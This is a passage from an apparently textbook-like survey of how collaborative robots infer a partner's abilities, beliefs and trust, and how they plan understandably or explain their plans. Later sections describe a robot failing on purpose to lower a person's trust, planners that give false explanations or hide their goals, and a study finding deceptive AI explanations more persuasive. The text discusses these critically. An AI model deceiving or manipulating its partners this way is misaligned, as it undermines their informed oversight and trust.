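CE-CM did less well in the cooking game *Overcooked*, again with simulated partners. After five tasks, it was wrong about roughly two of the ten capabilities on the list. It gave the partner far fewer impossible jobs than a robot that assumed the partner could do everything. But the partner overrode it about as often as before, except for a modest drop with one of the three types of partner. Several ways of making a salad are equally good, so the robot couldn't predict from the partner's capabilities which one they would choose.

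The problem is worse with real people, who may not follow the plan the robot expects. Suppose the partner can carry everything, and the robot's best plan for such a partner starts with them fetching the plates. If they fetch the glasses first, their actions may differ so much from the prediction that the robot rejects the correct list of what they can do. It may then keep no lists and learn nothing from the task, or keep a wrong list that happens to fit better.

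Tisnikar and colleagues' remedy, CE-CM-Div, generates up to 50 different plans for each capability list and keeps the list if any of the plans is close enough to what the pair did. To test it, they recorded 15 people playing 15 games each with a computer-controlled assistant. The game blocked certain actions and displayed which ones. Participants could see the assistant's next action and override it. Tisnikar and colleagues then ran CE-CM and CE-CM-Div on the recordings. CE-CM usually kept fewer than ten lists per task, while CE-CM-Div had kept between 120 and 175 after five tasks. The table shows the share of the ten capabilities that each method got wrong.

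| What the participant could not do | CE-CM | CE-CM-Div |
|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 |

CE-CM-Div was clearly better than CE-CM, but CE-CM was a weak baseline, since guessing each capability by tossing a coin would give an error of about 0.5. Participants who couldn't handle vegetables lacked three of the ten capabilities (lettuce, onion and tomato), and those who couldn't use either plate or deliver also lacked three. A robot that assumed participants in these two groups could do everything would have had an error of 0.30. CE-CM-Div had errors of 0.29 and 0.27, so it was barely more accurate than making no inference at all. Tisnikar and colleagues included the assumption of full capability as a baseline in their simulations but not in the human study.

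One likely reason is that CE-CM-Div checks only whether an able partner might have behaved as observed, not how often they would. An able partner sometimes leaves the pot, so one of the 50 plans for "can lift" may well have the robot carrying the pot. The observation then fits both "can lift" and "can't lift", so the robot keeps both kinds of list, and the probability of "can't" stays at 0.3 instead of rising to 0.52. Making the plans more varied doesn't solve this. Tisnikar and colleagues found that the estimates were best with moderate variety.

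Ye and colleagues' method takes frequency into account. It treats both robots as roughly Boltzmann-rational and scores each possible limit by how probable it makes the actions of both. Ye and colleagues compared it with CE-CM-Div on carrying tasks in which a helper watches two robots work together, then replaces one of them on a new task with obstacles. Across three settings, the helper succeeded in 63% to 93% of new tasks when it used estimates from Ye and colleagues' method, 37% to 56% when it used CE-CM-Div's, and 70% to 96% when it knew the true limits.

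The comparison favours Ye and colleagues' method, because they generated the demonstrations using the same model of behaviour that the method assumes. CE-CM-Div was also designed for yes-or-no abilities such as chopping, not for limits on how a joint moves. Neither result shows how well the methods would work with a person who isn't Boltzmann-rational.

### What the robot has to know already

CE-CM and CE-CM-Div both require the pair's shared goal and how each party values the different ways of reaching it. At the table, the robot is often unsure of both. If it doesn't know whether the partner wants soup at all, a pot left on the stove is weak evidence about their strength. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest estimating capabilities and preferences together, which neither of their methods does yet. The robot could then consider "can't lift it" and "would rather not" as rival explanations.

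The study did not test CE-CM-Div in live play. The assistant in the recorded games followed a fixed policy and never used the estimates, so the study can't show whether people would work better with a robot that used them. The participants' limits were also game rules, displayed on the screen. A person with a sore back may be able to lift the pot once but not twice, or may not know until they try. A value of one or zero can't represent either case.

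The methods also assume that the partner knows what both parties can do and corrects the robot whenever it gets in the way of the best joint plan. Many people will instead work around a clumsy robot without correcting it, and the robot would then treat the result as the plan they wanted. A partner may also misjudge the robot. If they think its grip is stronger than theirs, they may leave the pot for it even though they could lift it easily, and the robot would treat this as evidence that they can't.

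## What does the partner expect of the robot?

People judge a robot's plan by what they think the robot can do, so a good plan can look like a mistake. Suppose the robot is taking the pot of soup from the stove to the table. The direct route crosses a rug, where the robot's wheels slip, so its best route goes through the hall. The partner doesn't know that the wheels slip, so they may think the robot is making a mistake when it carries the soup out of the room.

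The robot planned with $M^R$, its model of itself. The partner judged the plan with $M^R_h$, the expected robot model, in which the wheels are fine, so the route through the hall seemed a pointless detour. The partner may grab the pot or stop trusting the robot with hot food. The robot could prevent this by taking a route the partner expects or by telling them about its wheels.

### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

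A robot's behaviour is *explicable* if it is close to what the partner expects. If the partner knows the robot is bringing the soup and expects it to cross the rug, crossing the rug is explicable and going through the hall is not.

*Legible* behaviour helps an observer who is unsure which model the robot is using, and in particular which goal it has. Suppose the napkins are at the left end of the sideboard and the glasses at the right. A robot fetching napkins can drive down the middle of the room and turn at the last moment, or it can head left from the start. Heading left is legible because the partner can soon tell what the robot is fetching. Here the robot reveals its own goal, whereas in the method of Ghose and colleagues (2026) it steered the person into revealing theirs.

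*Predictable* behaviour helps an observer who knows the robot's goal but not how the robot will reach it. If two routes round the table are equally short, the partner doesn't know which chair to pull in. If the robot's first step leaves only one short route, the partner can tell which chair is in the way. Sreedharan and colleagues score predictability in inverse proportion to the number of ways the observer thinks the plan could continue, so going from two ways to one doubles the score.

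A plan can have one of these properties without the others. Both ways round the table are explicable, but neither is predictable until the robot commits to one. Going through the hall is inexplicable, but once the robot is there, the rest of its route is predictable because the hall has only one other door.

### Doing what the partner expects

The robot can give up some efficiency to meet the partner's expectations. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, write the trade-off as

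$$\arg\min_{\pi}\;\big[\mathrm{cost}(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathrm{dist}(\pi, \pi')\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan the robot can carry out, $\pi'$ is the plan the person expects, and $\mathrm{dist}$ measures how different they are. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this difference should count when the robot chooses a plan.

Suppose the partner thinks that the direct route takes 4 steps, the route along the edge of the rug 5, and the route through the hall 7. The distance can then be the number of extra steps the partner thinks a route takes compared with the direct one. The actual effort each route takes the robot is different because it has wheels.

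| Route | Robot's cost | Distance | Total, α = 0.25 | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Along the edge | 8 | 1 | 8.25 | 9 | 11 |
| Through the hall | 7 | 3 | 7.75 | 10 | 16 |

The robot goes through the hall when the weight is low and struggles across the rug when it is high. At weights in between, it takes the edge, which is neither the route the partner expects nor the best one for the robot.

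This calculation requires the robot to know what the partner expects, which it usually doesn't. Zhang and colleagues avoid modelling these expectations by learning how people interpret the robot's actions. People watch a plan one action at a time and label each action with the task it seems to serve, if any. In one example, a rover has to store resources and make observations. When it moves towards a place worth observing, the observer labels the move "observe". The rover then turns back for no apparent reason, and the observer leaves that move unlabelled. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label.

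A *conditional random field*, a statistical model for labelling sequences, learns to predict these labels from the actions and the states they lead to. The planner can then estimate how people would label a plan that nobody has seen, and use the estimate to guide its search. The labels also include a guess at the robot's next task. Zhang and colleagues call a plan predictable if those guesses are right, which differs from the definition above.

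They tested the method with a robot arm that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to move, but people couldn't tell them from the light ones. The plan that took the least effort sometimes moved two light blocks onto a heavy one when moving the heavy block would have looked simpler. Thirteen people watched videos of the least-effort plans and the plans made with the learned labels for eight towers. They could assign a task to 77.8% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3% of those in the plans made with the labels. On average, they rated the least-effort plans 6.92 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the plans made with the labels 9.65.

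The towers were a favourable test because Zhang and colleagues picked cases in which the optimal plan was likely to confuse people, and there was only one task to recognize. In simulated rover problems, the predicted scores were often far off, ranging from about half to one and a half times the true value. Making the rover's plans more predictable also made them more explicable and lengthened them by about 6% on average.

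### Expectations that change during the task

The partner will learn from what the robot does. If it goes through the hall tonight, they may expect it to do so tomorrow. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, have the robot anticipate this. The robot keeps a probability $b_t(M)$ for each model $M$ that the person might have of it at step $t$, and predicts how each of its actions would change those probabilities. The score of a plan is the average, over its $T$ steps, of how strongly the person would expect the next action:

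$$E(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{M} b_t(M)\,P(a_t \mid M)$$

The planner then looks for the plan with the highest score after subtracting a weighted cost.

Suppose the partner starts with a probability of 0.2 that the robot avoids rugs. They think a robot that avoids rugs would go through the hall nine times in ten, and any other robot one time in ten. They therefore expect the hall route with probability 0.26 on the first trip. After seeing it once, they raise the probability that the robot avoids rugs to 0.69 by Bayes' rule, and expect the hall route with probability 0.65 on the next trip. A planner that treats expectations as fixed would count every trip as a surprise and might keep crossing the rug for no reason. (Hanni and Zhang's update is more elaborate, but works in the same direction.)

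The robot also has to be consistent. In one search-and-rescue example, a robot that is sensitive to heat avoids a long corridor near a fire. The supervisor infers that it is staying away from fire and would be confused if it then took a short passage past the flames, even though that route is optimal. The new planner chooses a slightly longer route instead.

In an online study, 60 people watched a taxi choose four of eight guests to pick up. Distant guests paid double. Hanni and Zhang told participants it was early morning so they would expect light traffic, but the taxi had information that traffic was heavy. Each participant saw one of three schedules.

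| Schedule | Taxi's payoff | Explicability score | Traffic, according to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed answers |
| Closest to initial expectations | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light |
| Anticipates changing expectations | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy |

The schedule that people expected lost money and left them with a false belief about the traffic. A robot that always does what its partner expects gives the partner no reason to revise those expectations, so the same misunderstanding may keep making the robot's plans worse.

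Participants also reported less mental workload with the third schedule, but the evidence is weak. The difference was significant at the 5% level when compared with the most profitable schedule (p = 0.016), but not when compared with the expected one (p = 0.064). Because there was only one schedule of each kind, the result could also depend on the particular guests.

### Correcting the partner's idea of the robot

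The robot can instead keep its best plan and explain it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that an explanation in terms of the robot's own model is a "soliloquy" if the listener has a different model. They propose *model reconciliation*, in which the robot looks for the differences between the two models that make the plan seem wrong and corrects the listener's model on those points.

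One example is Fetch, a robot with one arm and a torso that moves up and down. It has to carry a block from one place to another, and it can topple if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the danger would expect the same plan without the tuck, so tucking looks like a wasted action.

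The person's model lacks three facts:

- A: Moving requires a tucked arm.
- B: Moving requires a lowered torso.
- C: Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The person knows that the robot can lower its torso as a separate action. The robot could tell them all three, but it may need to mention only one. The table covers every combination.

| Facts the person learns | Shortest plan in the person's eyes | Robot's plan in the person's eyes |
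|---|---|---|
| None | 3 actions | One action too long |
| A | 4 actions | Optimal |
| B | 4 actions | Fails, because the torso is still up |
| C | 3 actions | One action too long |
| A and B | 5 actions | Fails, because the torso is still up |
| A and C | 4 actions | Optimal |
| B and C | 4 actions | Optimal |
| A, B and C | 4 actions | Optimal |

"Moving requires a tucked arm" is therefore the smallest complete explanation. To find it, the planner starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. Each time, it finds the best plan in the corrected model, and it stops when the robot's plan is at least as good as that one. Every correction has to bring the person's model closer to the robot's, so the explanation can't include anything that is false in the robot's model.

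The explanation fails if the person later learns B as well, because they move to the "A and B" row and think that the robot forgot to lower its torso. An explanation is *monotonic* if no other true fact about the robot can undo it. Chakraborti and colleagues give B and C as the monotonic explanation for Fetch. This leaves only A to learn, and the plan is still optimal after the person learns it. A and C would also be a monotonic explanation.

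In tests on standard planning problems, the smallest explanations were sometimes much shorter than the full list of differences. When the person's model of a block-stacking task had ten errors, correcting two or three was enough, though a monotonic explanation required three to five corrections. In a delivery task with five errors, the robot had to correct four or all five. The search can be slow, because each extra difference doubles the number of combinations. For one block-stacking problem, the search time rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten.

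The method assumes that the person can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. Someone with all the right facts about Fetch could do so, but a person with all the right facts about a fifty-step delivery schedule might still think the best schedule was a bad one. Correcting their facts would not help, because they can't do the calculation.

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues studied whether people explain plans this way. Participants played a robot in a damaged building and explained 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on the map. The 12 people who had no limit on what they could mark mostly corrected every difference, while the 10 who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. Both groups thought the corrections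 were necessary but were less sure they were sufficient, and many in the first group added written comments. A list of corrections apparently doesn't cover everything people want to say about a plan.

The smallest explanation isn't always unique either. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some corrections more than others even when the corrections are equivalent in theory. A planner that only counts facts has no basis for choosing between equally small explanations.

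A robot can also combine explaining with conforming. Sreedharan and colleagues describe planners that weigh the penalty for explaining against the penalty for following a less efficient plan. In the rug example, conforming fully means crossing the rug, which has a penalty 3 higher than the robot's best route, through the hall. If saying "my wheels slip on rugs" has a penalty of 0.3, as speaking did in earlier examples, the robot should say it and go through the hall. If the partner is on the phone and interrupting has a penalty of 5, the robot should cross the rug.

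### When the robot is unsure what the partner expects

The search for an explanation starts from the person's model, which the robot can only estimate. Suppose the Fetch robot doesn't know whether the person has already learned B (that moving requires a lowered torso). If they haven't, telling them A is enough. If they have, telling them A puts them in the "A and B" row, where the plan still looks wrong. Telling them A and C works in both cases.

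An explanation that works for every candidate model is safe, but it can be long when there are many. If the robot has a probability for each candidate, it can decide whether the extra length is worthwhile, using the same test as for correcting a false belief. With the earlier penalties of 4 for a mistake and 0.3 for speaking, it should also mention C only if the chance that the person has already learned B is above 0.075.

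*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) extends model reconciliation to cases where the robot is uncertain what the person believes. It represents this uncertainty with probabilities, arguing that a single definite guess is more likely to be inaccurate. The 2017 paper suggests refining the robot's estimate by talking with the person, so a follow-up question that shows confusion would be evidence about the person's model.

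If the robot has no list of candidates, it can learn to predict the effect of an explanation directly. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) trains a stand-in for the person's model in advance, using people's feedback on the robot's actions. Like other learned scores, the stand-in doesn't identify what the person misunderstood.

### Trust as a hidden variable

A partner also has expectations about how likely the robot is to succeed. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) represent these expectations as a single trust score from 1 to 7. The robot can't observe the score, so they treat it as the hidden variable in a POMDP, which they call the trust-POMDP.

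A robot and a person have to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it try or steps in and takes the object. The team earns 1 point for each bottle the robot clears, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If the robot drops an object, the team loses 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass, but nothing for a bottle. If the person steps in, the score doesn't change.

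The model has two learned parts. One describes how trust $\theta$ changes after an outcome $e$, such as "the robot cleared a bottle":

$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_e\,\theta_t + \beta_e,\ \sigma_e)$$

This is a normal distribution whose average depends on the previous level of trust and on what just happened. The other part describes what the person does. Their trust determines the probability $b$ that they give to the robot succeeding with this object, and they let it try with probability

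$$P(\text{let it try}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b\,r^S + (1-b)\,r^F)}}$$

where $r^S$ and $r^F$ are the points for success and failure. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, one of which is worth zero. The formula gives the following chances that the person will let the robot try:

| Person's estimate of success, $b$ | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
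| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

The person's trust matters little when the robot handles a bottle, because a failure would do no harm, but it matters a great deal for the glass. A robot that can handle every object should therefore start with the bottles and leave the glass until the person has seen it succeed.

Chen and colleagues fitted their model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high. A model that included trust fitted people's choices only slightly better than one that didn't (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), even though it had at least three more parameters.

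They then compared the trust-POMDP robot with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. Neither robot saw the trust ratings or dropped anything in this experiment. The trust-POMDP robot cleared the bottles first, as expected. In the online version, with 201 participants, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass with this robot than with the other. With 20 participants and a physical robot, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot also scored significantly more points in both settings.

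However, average trust developed similarly with the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early success with the glass impresses people more than a later one, and that this made up for the extra interventions. The experiments also do not show how much the POMDP contributed, because they did not include a robot that simply followed the rule "safe objects first". Such a robot would have cleared the table in much the same order without estimating trust.

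### Failing on purpose

Too much trust can also hurt the team. If the robot drops the glass nine times in ten, letting it try loses 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8), so the person should step in. Chen and colleagues computed what the trust-POMDP robot would do in this case if it could also fail deliberately.

The robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If they step in, trust is already low and the robot doesn't need to reduce it. If they let it try, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles before reaching for the glass. The person is then likely to stop it. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, while one designed to maximize trust scored −1.65.

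No participant encountered a robot that failed on purpose. In the simulation, the robot also lost little by failing deliberately, because Chen and colleagues cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 and set no penalty for dropping one. The result still supports their more general claim that a robot shouldn't always try to maximize trust.

The dropped bottles also mislead the person. The robot is good with bottles and bad with glasses, but the model has only one number for trust, so the robot can warn about the glass only by lowering trust in everything. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that modeling trust with several dimensions might be more accurate. Their robot arm couldn't speak, but a robot that can speak would do better to say "I often drop glasses". The method also depends on people believing the failures are real, and the model assumes that they don't expect the robot to deceive them.

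### Using the model to mislead

A robot that can predict which facts will make its plan look right can also predict which falsehoods will do so. The only safeguard in the 2017 paper is the rule that corrections must agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, the same search would produce explanations that are false according to that model. For example, the robot could say that the rug is wet when it is dry.

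Sreedharan and colleagues discuss why a cooperative robot might lie to a teammate, either to persuade them to do something that would help the team or because the true explanation might take too long to give or understand. They also note that lying can be harder to compute. If the person is wrong about three facts, an honest robot has at most eight models of the person's beliefs to consider. If the robot can change the person's beliefs about any of twenty facts, including those the person has right, it has about a million.

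False explanations can persuade people. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 participants rated news headlines as true or false before and after reading an AI system's verdict. The language model GPT-3 had written honest explanations for some verdicts and deceptive ones for others. Systems that gave deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. This result may not carry over from news headlines to a robot explaining its plan to a teammate, who can often check the facts directly, such as whether the rug is wet.

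Robots can also mislead through their actions. In *obfuscation*, the reverse of legibility, the robot acts so that several goals remain plausible. Sreedharan and colleagues describe plans that keep at least $k$ goals consistent with everything an observer has seen. An observer might run the same planning program with each possible goal and check which one reproduces the robot's behaviour. To keep this from revealing its goal, the robot picks one of the $k$ goals at random, plans as if that were its real goal, and then looks for a plan that reaches its true goal but looks the same to the observer. If the goals are independent, even an observer with unlimited computing power has at most a $1/k$ chance of identifying the true one.

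A robot can also be clear to a friend and obscure to an opponent if they see different things. In one example, two packages are at factory A and two are at factory B, and a truck collects two of the four, which makes six possible pairs. A friendly observer can see which factory each collected package came from, but a hostile one can't. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend can only narrow the six pairs to four. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which packages it has, while all six pairs remain possible to the opponent.

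*Deception* in this literature means making a false goal look more likely than the true one. It is hard to sustain when the observer can see everything, because the robot eventually gets so close to its real destination that no other goal is as plausible. These results are proofs and algorithms that assume the robot knows what the observer can see and how the observer reasons. A partner at the dinner table would be easier to mislead than an adversary, because the partner isn't expecting deception.

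The main defence of such methods is that they can protect privacy or help the team. Sreedharan and colleagues cite user studies in which ordinary people seemed open to a robot lying if the lie was guaranteed to benefit the team. But a robot can rarely guarantee this, because its sensors may be faulty or it may have overlooked something. People may also forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie that went wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore call for more work on modelling trust and on when a system could be confident enough to lie.

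They also propose that AI systems should understand people's mental models without exploiting them to cause harm. That principle would rule out a robot that cheats its partner, but not one that drops bottles for the partner's own good. A ban on false statements wouldn't rule it out either, because the robot says nothing. (Whether an AI that shares a person's goals may still withhold what it has seen is a question for a later section.)

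Even a true explanation can rely on the partner's ignorance. The shortest explanation for Fetch, "moving requires a tucked arm", works only if the person doesn't learn about the torso. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that minimal explanations could count as lies by omission. A stricter rule would require monotonic explanations, which still hold when the person learns everything else in the robot's model. In the block-stacking tests, monotonic explanations needed one to three more facts than minimal ones.

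## What goes wrong when the robot's assumptions about people are false?

Suppose the glasses and plates were both three steps to the partner's left until someone moved the plates to a spot three steps to the right. The partner steps left. Using the same goal calculation as before, a robot that assumes the partner knows where the plates are now gives a probability of 0.88 that the partner wants glasses.

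But a partner who missed the move would also step left to get plates. If the robot allows an even chance of this, it expects someone who wants plates to step left with probability 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.88, or 0.5. Then

$$P(\text{glasses} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.64$$

The gap widens if the partner keeps going left:

| Steps to the left | Glasses, if the robot assumes they know | Glasses, if it allows for a missed move |
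|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.67 |

The robot in the right-hand column is uncertain, and evidence helps it a little. The first step cuts the probability that the partner wants plates and knows where they are from 25% to 4%. After that, the probability of the likelier remaining explanation stays near two thirds, because both remaining explanations predict the same steps. The robot in the middle column has an error in its model, so if the partner wants plates and missed the move, each step makes the robot more confident in the wrong item.

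The same error also stops the robot from asking. The earlier penalties were 4 for fetching the wrong item and 0.3 for a question. After two steps, the overconfident robot estimates that fetching the glasses has an expected penalty of 0.07, which is less than 0.3, so it fetches them without asking. If there really is an even chance that the partner missed the move, the expected penalty for fetching them is 1.35, which is more than the penalty for a question.

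### Learning what a person wrongly believes

A missed move is easy to allow for once someone has thought of it, but other false beliefs are harder to list, such as a wrong idea of how a machine responds to its controls. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a way to infer a person's beliefs about *dynamics*, the rules for how actions change the world. They assume that actions that look clumsy may be nearly optimal given what the person believes about the dynamics.

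Their method has two stages. In the first, people perform tasks whose goals the system already knows, and the system looks for the dynamics $T$ that would make their actions most sensible. It treats people as Boltzmann-rational and calculates $Q$ for each action as

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is a value, so higher is better. The average is over the states $s'$ that the person expects to follow the action, not those that actually follow. In the second stage, the system uses the learned $T$ to work out what the person is trying to do in a new task.

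In one experiment, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. Without help, they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and often crashed. A system then helped by estimating where the player expected the lander to go next and choosing the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. However, nobody knows what the players believed, and the experiment compared the help only with no help. The help also slowed the lander by 30%, which might have made the game easier whether or not the system was right about the players' beliefs.

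Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, infer people's beliefs and preferences together from their ratings of a robot. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner skips the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors, and an owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating. A robot that doesn't account for the owner's ignorance will learn the wrong behavior from that rating.

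Their model assumes that the person works out what the robot should do, given their own preferences and their own idea of its abilities, and rates it by how well it conforms. If $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is how strongly the person expects the robot's $i$-th action, the predicted rating is

$$\hat{\gamma} = \gamma_{\max}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating. Two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 would earn 60% of the maximum. The program then searches for a distribution over preferences and beliefs that accounts for all the ratings.

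In Gong and Zhang's user study, a robot fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. It could hold an umbrella, but might then spill the coffee. One group rated a humanoid robot and another a wheeled one, with 12 valid responses in each. Before seeing any demonstrations, participants thought the humanoid was more likely to spill while holding the umbrella, although the task was set up so that it was less likely to. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The method recovered both differences from the ratings. A version that assumed participants' beliefs about the robots were accurate gave the opposite result for the second difference, that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. This shows that ignoring a false belief can reverse a conclusion, but the test was small and checked only which group cared more.

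### When a false belief looks like a preference

A partner who opens the empty cupboard may think the plates are still inside, or may want to check whether the shelf needs wiping. If both explanations give every observed action the same probability, updating by Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between their probabilities. Which explanation the robot considers more likely then depends entirely on what it assumed before it saw anything. Researchers call this *non-identifiability*.

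This problem limits both methods. Reddy and colleagues could have left the goals unknown in their first stage, but found that this usually made the beliefs too hard to learn. Even knowing the goals may not be enough. If the system watches someone pursue only one target, their actions fit the belief that every button leads straight to it. The system needs to see several tasks to rule this out, because one set of beliefs then has to explain the person's actions in all of them. At the table, the robot could learn more from seeing the partner fetch a plate for some other purpose than from watching any number of steps to the left.

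Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that nobody can separate a person's preferences from their way of reasoning without assuming something about one of them. Gong and Zhang argue that the proof doesn't apply directly to their method, because they fix how people turn preferences and beliefs into ratings and infer only the preferences and beliefs. But they accept that several combinations of preferences and beliefs may still fit the same ratings, and that the choice between them depends partly on the method's starting assumptions.

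Until recently there was little direct evidence that false beliefs distort feedback on multi-step plans. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomized trial in which 211 people helped an elf plan a route past holes to reach a cookie. Some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf walk, so they couldn't revise their beliefs about the ground by watching it. Participants chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, or placed obstacles to make the elf plan again.

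People who thought the ground was slippery favoured routes further from the holes. The change in perceived risk shifted feedback by about 0.46 standard deviations. A robot that assumed everyone knew the true state of the ground would have concluded that some people just prefer longer routes. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from one to another probably wouldn't fix this.

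The instructions also changed feedback in ways that the measured beliefs didn't explain. Some participants may just have done what they thought the text was hinting at. Most were students, and the two descriptions of the ground were much further apart than most real misunderstandings would be. (Belief models for an overseer's feedback come up in a later section.)

### Being slightly wrong about how people choose

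A robot can also be wrong about how its partner reasons, even when it models their beliefs correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, compares robots that know what kind of irrationality a simulated person has with robots that always assume Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. The robot assumes that they considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the other.

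No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the reward the robot infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied robots that pick whichever reward makes the observed actions most probable, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They measured the error in the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model and the person give every action the same probability.

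Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, such as turning by any angle, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's behaviour and still lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. The squared error can exceed half the largest value possible. Suppose the partner turned by exactly 31.4 degrees because of a quirk that favours that angle and has nothing to do with their goal. A model that leaves out the quirk is still almost right overall, since this is one angle among infinitely many. But that angle is the robot's only evidence, so it can infer the wrong reward. The proof puts quirks at exactly the observed actions, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

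Under further conditions, the expected error stays in proportion to the model error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde{\theta}$ is the inferred reward, $\pi^*$ is the person's actual behavior, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the robot's model of that behavior. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once an increase in the reward for something has made an action less attractive, further increases never make it more attractive. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, though many natural biases seem to satisfy it.

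The bound is of little use in the case of the moved plates because it assumes that the data identify a single reward, and in this case they don't. The model error isn't small either. The robot expects that a partner who wants plates will step left 12% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them, and gradually mixed this imitation into a model of near-perfect play. The inferred reward improved as the model came closer to the imitation. This was a fairly easy test, because every change moved the model straight towards the right answer. A developer who improves a model by guesswork can't be sure that each change will do the same.

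### Partners who may or may not be teaching

In an assistance game, a partner who wants glasses may turn left early to show the robot that goal. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call such a partner *pedagogic*, and one who only pursues the goal *literal*. They ask which kind of partner the robot should assume when it doesn't know which it has.

Let $H_0$ be a literal person and $H_1$ a pedagogic one, and let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the robots that respond best to each. If $U$ is the payoff they share, then

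$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The first step holds because $R_0$ is the best response to a literal person, and the last because $R_1$ is the best response to a pedagogic one. The middle step assumes that trying to teach $R_0$ works at least as well as not trying. Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher. In the earlier example, the robot brought napkins because it wrongly assumed its partner was teaching, when the partner was just walking to the glasses.

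Milli and Dragan tested this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some knew that a learner would study their route and that the learner's points would count towards their own bonus. The robot had to work out which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, assuming people were teaching when they were being literal was the worse mistake. More surprisingly, the robot that assumed literal behaviour did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. The teaching model better described only 70% of them. Simulations suggested that this mixture explained only part of the result.

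The teaching model was also better than the literal one at predicting what these people would do, and still led to worse inferences. Milli and Dragan proved that this can happen with a small example, which works just as well at the table. Over nine dinners, the partner's first steps are:

| What the partner wants | Left | Straight ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses (3 dinners) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
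| Plates (6 dinners) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

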